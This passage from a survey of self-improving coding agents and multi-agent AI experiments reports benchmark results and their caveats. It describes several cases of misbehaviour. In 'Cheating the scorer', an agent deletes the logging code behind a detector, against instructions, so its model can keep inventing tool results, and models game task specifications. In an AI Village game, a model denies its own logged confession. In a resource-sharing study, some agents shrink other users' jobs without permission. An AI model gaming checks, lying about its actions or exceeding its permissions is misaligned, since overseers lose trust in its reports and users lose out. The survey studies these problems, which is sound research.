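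| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest agent, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent wrote every modification, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. So almost two-thirds of the gain did not require a better agent to write the modifications. The other 11 points are evidence that better coding agents also make better changes to themselves. But a SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead on that benchmark is unlikely to be luck.

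The Polyglot scores are somewhat inflated, though. The best agent solved 38.0% of the sample but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about the same on both. When a system picks the highest scorer out of many agents, it partly picks the one that happened to suit the sample.

#### Why it can pay to keep a worse agent

An invented example shows how an archive can beat a search that always copies the best agent. Agent A solves 20% of the tasks and has two children, B and C. B tries every task twice and solves 30%. C has a new tool for editing single lines, but the tool has a bug, so C solves only 18%. The system favours agents with high scores and few children, so in this example each agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of children.

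| Agent | Score | Children | Weight | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 6.7 | 12% |
| B | 30 | 0 | 30 | 55% |
| C | 18 | 0 | 18 | 33% |

A search that always copies the best agent will choose B, and it will stall at 32% if B's design can't get past that. With the archive, C has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. C's child might fix the bug and reach 28%, which is still worse than B, and a grandchild might add second attempts and reach 45%. Copying only the best agent would have ended this line at C. Using the archive makes it possible to find the grandchild, but some rounds are spent on agents that lead nowhere.

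Similarly, in the real SWE-bench run, two of the final best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, at rounds 4 and 56.

### Sharing between branches

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent inherits changes from its ancestors but learns nothing from other branches. If agents in one branch develop a good editing tool and agents in another develop a good way to run tests, no agent will have both unless one of them is reinvented in the other branch. Group-Evolving Agents lets two parent agents read each other's records before each modifies its own code. The records include earlier changes to each parent's scaffold and one of its failed task attempts, with the logs and result.

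It helps if the parents are good at different things. The system therefore compares which test tasks each agent solved and calculates its novelty, the average distance from its four most similar neighbours. It then selects the two agents with the highest values of

$$\text{score} = \text{success rate}\times\sqrt{\text{novelty}}$$

For example, an agent with a success rate of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.10. One with a success rate of 0.4 but a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.12, so the system ranks it higher.

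Weng and colleagues compared this with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. On SWE-bench, each method created 60 agents, using the same models in the same order, at a cost of about $13,000.

| Measure | Darwin Gödel Machine, rerun | Group-Evolving Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent on SWE-bench | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Fifth-best agent on SWE-bench | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Best agent on Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |
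| Useful tool changes in the best SWE-bench agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Average rounds needed to repair a planted bug | 5.0 | 1.4 |

The tool changes are the most informative result because they suggest how sharing helped. In the rerun without sharing, other branches had discovered all four changes that the best agent lacked. With sharing, five of the eight changes in the best agent came from different parents. The repair test is less surprising because Weng and colleagues paired each broken agent with a working one whose records it could read.

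The scores don't isolate the effect of sharing, because the two methods also chose parents differently. A version that kept the novelty rule but hid the other parent's records would show how much of the 14-point lead came from sharing. The rise from a starting score of 20.0% to 71.0% is also not all self-improvement, because Weng and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of each SWE-bench run. Both methods switched models, so they can still be compared with each other, but neither final score can be compared directly with the original system's 50.0%, which came from an older model.

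### Do the gains carry over?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their best agents' improvements carried over to other models and to the benchmark the agents hadn't evolved on.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
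| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent from SWE-bench did well nearly everywhere, probably because precise editing is useful in any coding task. The one from Polyglot gained little more than a point when switched to a Claude model. Its changes may have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, which is true of the first agent but an overstatement for the second. Weng and colleagues report gains with several GPT and Claude models on both benchmarks, and attribute them to changes in workflow and tools rather than in prompts for a particular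 model.

All these tests measure coding ability. That suits the Darwin Gödel Machine, since modifying a scaffold is itself a coding task, but an agent that gets better at fixing Python projects won't necessarily get better at choosing a research question.

#### Cheating the scorer

Zhang and colleagues also used their system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When given a very long prompt, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, the scaffold added special markers to its log whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call.

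One agent soon got a perfect score of 2.0. Although instructed not to change the markers, it had removed the code that logged them, so the detector found nothing and the model could go on inventing results. Another agent reached 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting imaginary tool calls from the output. The agents couldn't see the detector's code in this experiment. Agents cheated more often when they could see it, so hiding the scorer reduces cheating but doesn't prevent it.

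Faulty scorers can reward bad solutions even if no agent sets out to cheat. Before using the computer-systems tasks, Qu and colleagues found that one scorer gave points to invalid schedules and another ignored any test case on which a solution crashed. A search that makes hundreds of attempts could easily find such errors by chance and then build on them. Stronger models don't remove the problem. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three frontier models tried to shorten the training of an image classifier. According to the title, Claude Fable 5 was the best both at the task and at getting around the intent of its rules.

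### What stays fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit its own archive or its rule for choosing parents. Some successors change this part. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. In the invented example, this would give C credit for its grandchild. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

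The fixed weights matter more, because new models have clearly raised scores beyond anything these scaffold searches achieved. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports a SWE-bench score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with the 71.0% that Group-Evolving Agents reached on an older model. The scaffolds differ, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the newer model's effect. Fixed weights also limit an agent to what it can learn from text in its prompt, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) suggests that this is a weakness. AI systems struggled on its EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether they learn from experience.

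Agents have begun to train models as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how, in 2026, Sol carried out the later stage of Luna's training from a fairly vague prompt. This is self-improvement in the third sense only if the two models count as one system, because Sol's weights didn't change. For the improvement to be recursive, a model would have to train a successor that is better than itself at training models. Anthropic said in June that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human help, had not happened but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

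### From scores to open research

Designing a better successor would take research as well as engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions about AI that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering themselves and wrote papers. Researchers from the original studies reviewed the papers and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same kinds of failure when they repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and a different scaffold.

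Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and reviewers who have already answered a question may expect an answer like their own. One reviewer, Stephan Rabanser, was also on the study's core team. Still, the failures are consistent with what happened in the Station, where agents ran competent experiments but often chose questions that an expert found unimportant.

The systems in this section avoid that difficulty because a human has chosen the question and written a program to score the answers. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that many open problems have no such program, and suggest that the scorer may have to develop along with the solutions. On the processor task, CORAL's agents could drop a bad idea as soon as its score came back, and they did so hundreds of times in one run, whereas a panel of experts could not review 596 papers that quickly.

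## Controlled tests of groups against single agents

CORAL's group of four agents beat the best of four agents working separately, but it probably made more than twice as many attempts. Similar doubts apply to most of the platforms covered so far. Even the Station's builders matched their baselines only on experiment time, not on how much text the models produced. Since late 2025, several research teams have tested groups under more controlled conditions. The groups often did no better than one good agent and sometimes did much worse, depending on the task.

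### What makes a comparison fair

A fair test gives the group and the single agent the same models and the same total compute, which researchers usually count in tokens or steps. It compares the group with its best member working alone or with several independent attempts.

Suppose three agents repair bugs, and a test suite recognises a correct repair. One agent working alone repairs 40% of the bugs. Three agents that share a chat repair 78%, and the chat is full of suggestions and thanks. Cooperation seems to have nearly doubled their success. But if three agents never exchange a word and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

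$$1-0.6^3\approx 78\%$$

So the chat added nothing. If the group had repaired 90%, the other 12 points would be evidence of cooperation.

Researchers need to measure this baseline because attempts by the same model are rarely independent. If the model repaired the same 40% of bugs on every try, three separate tries would still repair only 40%, and the group's 78% would be impressive.

A group's accuracy also depends on how it settles on an answer. Without a test suite, the agents might vote. If each agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among three agents is right only 65% of the time, although at least one of them is right 94% of the time.

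A group of agents can cost more than a single agent even when each agent uses fewer tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in teams building web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as teams grew. For example, if one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight use 30,000 each, the average falls by 70% but the total rises to 240,000.

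### Splitting a fixed budget

In one of the largest tests of this kind, researchers at Google and MIT compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*). In independent groups, agents worked alone and the software joined their answers without comparing them. Decentralised groups debated as equals, centralised ones had an orchestrator, and hybrid ones had an orchestrator and some direct contact between members. Each group had the same total step limit as a single agent, so each member could take fewer steps.

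The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent | Independent group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81%, centralised |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9%, decentralised |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6%, decentralised |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | +2%, independent |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −2%, hybrid |
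| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39%, hybrid |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. Independent agents achieved about 70% of the best group's gain without communicating, so most of the benefit came from working in parallel. The orchestrator probably accounts for much of the rest.

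Planning tasks in Minecraft are short chains of dependent steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary. Splitting the budget between agents adds to the group's disadvantage. If a task takes six steps in order and the budget is 12 steps, one agent can finish it, but three agents with four steps each have to hand over unfinished work to complete it.

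Kim and colleagues report that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as single agents, although elsewhere the paper describes total tokens as matched. If the groups did use more, their losses are more convincing and their gains less so.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent scored above about 45%. This threshold is only a rough guide, because groups still did slightly better on office tasks, which were above it, and barely better on command-line tasks, which were below it. The best models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the frontier. Newer models would pass the threshold on more tasks, so if it still holds, groups should help less often than they did in 2025.

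### Why groups don't listen to their expert

A group could still be worthwhile if its members knew different things. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of four agents that discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

Three of the tasks come from research on human teams. In two, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they are for survival after an imaginary crash on the Moon or fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. The team's error is the total number of places by which its rankings differ from the correct ones, so putting the 13th item in 8th place adds 5. Experts supplied the correct rankings for the survival tasks. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the experts' reasoning or, for the election, facts about the candidates that the other agents lacked. They then compared the team's error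 with that agent's error when it worked alone.

| Task | Extra error, expert unidentified | Extra error, expert identified |
|---|---|---|
| Moon crash | 79% | 82% |
| Yacht fire | 56% | 59% |
| Choosing a student president | 99% | 74% |

On the survival tasks, knowing who the expert was made no real difference. The other agents treated the expert's view as one opinion among several. In one discussion of a heating unit, the expert explained that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and that spacesuits control temperature, so the unit should not move up the list. Another agent acknowledged this, then wrote "I propose a compromise" and suggested 8th place. Earlier studies found that human teams usually match their expert's performance once they know who the expert is.

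Teams in which agents proposed more compromises did worse on the Moon and president tasks, and teams in which agents deferred to the expert did better. The yacht task showed the same pattern, but not strongly enough to rule out chance. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes the compromising, but they didn't compare the models with versions that lacked this training. Larger teams fell further behind their expert. But averaging also protected teams, whose results barely suffered when one member tried to sabotage the ranking.

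The paper's most prominent number, a loss of 41.1%, compares the team with a hypothetical selector that picks the right answer whenever any member has it. The number comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The table shows results for this and four other benchmarks, each with 100 questions.

| Benchmark | Vote only | Team | Team that knows the expert | Best single model | Perfect selector |
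|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79.0% |
| MMLU Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |

The loss is $(47.5-28)/47.5\approx 41\%$. But no real system has a perfect selector, and the team scored only one point below its best model. The abstract also mistakenly attributes the figure to teams that knew who the expert was; it comes from teams that didn't know. Teams that knew which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but a user would rarely know in advance which model is strongest.

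The team's clearest loss to the fair baseline was on MATH-500, where it scored 10.5 points lower. The team was a deliberate mix of strong and weak models, and a vote gives each the same weight. Someone who already knows which model is best would do better to use it alone.

### Creative ideas

Many problems have no correct answer for an expert to know. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, asked teams of three or six humans, and teams of three or six agents, for one creative solution to a problem. The problems ranged from plastic waste to an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Five people rated each idea without knowing where it came from, and the researchers calculated

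$$\text{creativity}=\text{novelty}\times\text{usefulness}$$

The score is novelty multiplied by usefulness, each rated from 0 to 1. A strange idea with a novelty of 0.9 and a usefulness of 0.2 scores 0.18, while a moderately new and useful idea, with 0.5 for each, scores 0.25.

Agent teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151. The agents' ideas were much more novel than the human teams' and about equally useful. The human teams had up to 12 minutes per problem, and their members came mostly from university mailing lists, so they weren't professional inventors.

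Teamwork explains little of this lead. Single agents already scored far above the human teams, at 0.253 to 0.306 depending on the model. With OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting, a single agent scored 0.306, a team that generated and rated ideas without discussing them scored 0.322, and the best team scored 0.345. Some of the increase from 0.322 to 0.345 comes from picking the best of several team designs after seeing the results.

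Discussion helped GPT-4.1 much more. Its teams scored 0.212 without discussion and 0.308 when they repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with earlier ones. The effect remained after Hu and colleagues adjusted for the number of tokens, so extra text doesn't explain it. They suggest that reasoning models already do something like this discussion internally. Both models are old, and if they're right, current reasoning models would gain little from discussion. Teams of six did no better than teams of three.

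### Tasks that need several agents

A group has an obvious advantage when one agent can't do the task alone. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) presents ALEM, a test in which a warrior, a forager and a miner share a survival world similar to Minecraft. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target at the same moment, while in others one agent starts and another must finish within a limited time.

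A single number, $\alpha$, sets the difficulty of coordination, while the map stays the same. As $\alpha$ rises, more tasks need all three agents, handovers must happen faster, and agents are less likely to succeed outside their own speciality. Their chance of success there is $1-\alpha$, which is 70% on the easy setting and 10% on the hard one. The scores below are shares of the maximum reward on the hard setting.

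| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Networks trained in the game for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 was fairly good at ordinary tasks and traded more items than any other model, but it earned little from coordination. The agents helped one another but did not carry out a joint plan. Handovers were easier than simultaneous actions. In the strictest category of simultaneous actions, even Gemini earned only 18% of the reward. The hardest task was joint construction, which required agents to gather materials over a long period, meet at one site and build together. Only Gemini earned more than 2% of the available reward for it.

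Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its score on ordinary tasks fell by only about two points. This is strong evidence that communication helped, but the test world was designed to require it. Six mixed-model teams all coordinated worse than their members did, on average, when each played with copies of itself. Other models have since overtaken the two leading models in the study, so the low scores may be out of date.

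### False group memories

Messages can also spread errors. In the AI Village, the claim about Heifer's endorsement spread through a shared memory, but nobody had planned this, so it is hard to say how much each message contributed. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such errors with 13 models and 4,838 multiple-choice questions.

1. The researchers asked an agent a question on its own and recorded its answer.
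2. They showed it a conversation in which other agents argued for a particular wrong answer and cited false evidence.
3. In the short-term test, they asked the question again straight away.
4. In the long-term test, a model first condensed the conversation into a short summary. The agent then answered in a new conversation with only this summary as its memory.

They measured the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. If an agent gets 80 of 100 questions right alone and then changes 20 of those answers to wrong ones, the rate is 25%. These are the results when the other agents had no special roles.

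| Model | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

GPT-5 often gave in during the conversation but rarely repeated the error afterwards. Llama did worse with the summary, perhaps because the summary kept the conclusion but left out weak arguments that might have raised doubts. A model can also change its answer simply because someone asks twice, so a rate as low as 3% may have little to do with the group.

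The effect grew with the number of other agents and levelled off at about seven. When the agents had roles, such as an authority who endorses the false claim, the effect peaked at six. With nine or more, the subject made fewer errors than it did alone. Xu and colleagues think such a large, coordinated group made the subject suspicious. A suspicious subject could have ruled out the answer the group was pushing, which would make a multiple-choice question easier.

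Instructing agents to settle on their own answer before considering the group's answer reduced GPT-4o's short-term rate from 46.0% to 17.8%. A Llama model trained only to resist false claims abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers when the group was right. Adding examples of good advice to the training reduced this to 1.1% and kept most of the resistance to false claims.

None of these models is current, and the other agents were following a script. But newer agents have doubted good evidence even when no agent was following a script. Asterisk describes a game in the AI Village in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the group chat that it was the day's saboteur, then denied having said so. Opus 4.6 presented timestamped logs, but Sonnet 4.5 still denied it. Other agents began to doubt the logs, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

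### Who is responsible for safety?

Agents in a group can also have the right information but leave others to act on it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and the classic example is a bystander who doesn't help because other people are present. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in teams of Claude agents.

In their main task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be

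$$\frac{27\times 4000+73\times 500}{100}=\$1{,}445$$

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. A single agent built the whole program, while in the team a manager divided it into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. Programs by teams running on Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about one for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1.

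Another Claude model read the transcripts and found that Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm. Teams tested less often even though a run counted as tested if any one of the team's nine agents had tested the program. Across all five models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 0.039, so these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap.

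The reader model had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels and exaggerated this link. It had to support each label with a quotation, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

#### Which remedies worked

Group chats and code reviews didn't reliably help, even when the reviews focused on safety. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably help either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document alone barely changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably helped by making them more cautious about their own parts.

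In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. The same combination of remedies worked for most models, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest here, at three points. So a model's result on one task doesn't predict how a team of its copies will behave on another. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote proposals for consulting clients, and an independent ethics lead had a similar benefit for Opus 4.1.

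### When each user has their own agent

Srinivasan's agents all worked for the same client, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the users share something scarce. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that received everybody's requests. The results below are for Claude Opus 5. They show the share of the best possible outcome or, for the clinic, the share of urgent patients whose booking succeeded without leaving another patient stranded.

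| Shared resource | Coordinator | Separate agents | Remedy that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead that ranks jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | Giving every agent the priority order |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Firm rules about urgent bookings |

In a fourth setting, agents placed a group food order or booked a trip. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

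The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, fewer agents acted at all as teams grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so the group's total can improve while some users lose out.

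At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often offered urgent patients a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. More communication didn't solve this, and Opus 5 teams scored 81% without messaging and 70% with it. All agents could still read shared patient notes, which may have been enough. With firm booking rules, the Opus 5 team reached 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. But the coordinator didn't have those rules, so this doesn't show that a team is better.

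Group orders failed partly because of timing. Other agents nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context window only 47–67% of the time when it paid. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders unchanged, 45.5% succeeded. With a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded. When only a lead agent could pay, 47.4% succeeded, although leads had worked well for the computing budget.

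A coordinator isn't always possible, since users may not want to give all their information to one agent. It avoids many of these problems because it reads every request in a single context window. The comparison therefore shows what is lost when each user has a separate agent, and is weaker evidence on whether several agents should share one user's work.

### Results by type of task

The table groups the findings by what the task demands. The last column lists some of the newest models in each study.

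| Task | Result for groups | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that agents can do separately | Large gains, mostly without communication | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| A chain of dependent steps | Large losses | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Questions on which one member knows most | Level with the best member or worse | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Creative ideas | Modest gains over one agent | o3, GPT-4.1 |
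| Actions that need several agents | Messages help, but scores are low | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Recalling facts after others argue for a false answer | Many agents adopt the error | GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet |
| A safety goal that spans everyone's work | Less safe, unless one agent is in charge of safety | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 |
| A scarce resource shared by several users | Worse than one coordinator | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 |

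Only the studies in the last two rows used models close to the current ones. The exact scores in the other rows are probably out of date, but some of the explanations don't depend on a particular model. For example, splitting a fixed budget always leaves each agent with fewer steps, and a vote always gives a weak member as much weight as a strong one. Agents' willingness to compromise or believe a false claim could change with training, as Xu and colleagues' experiments with Llama suggest.
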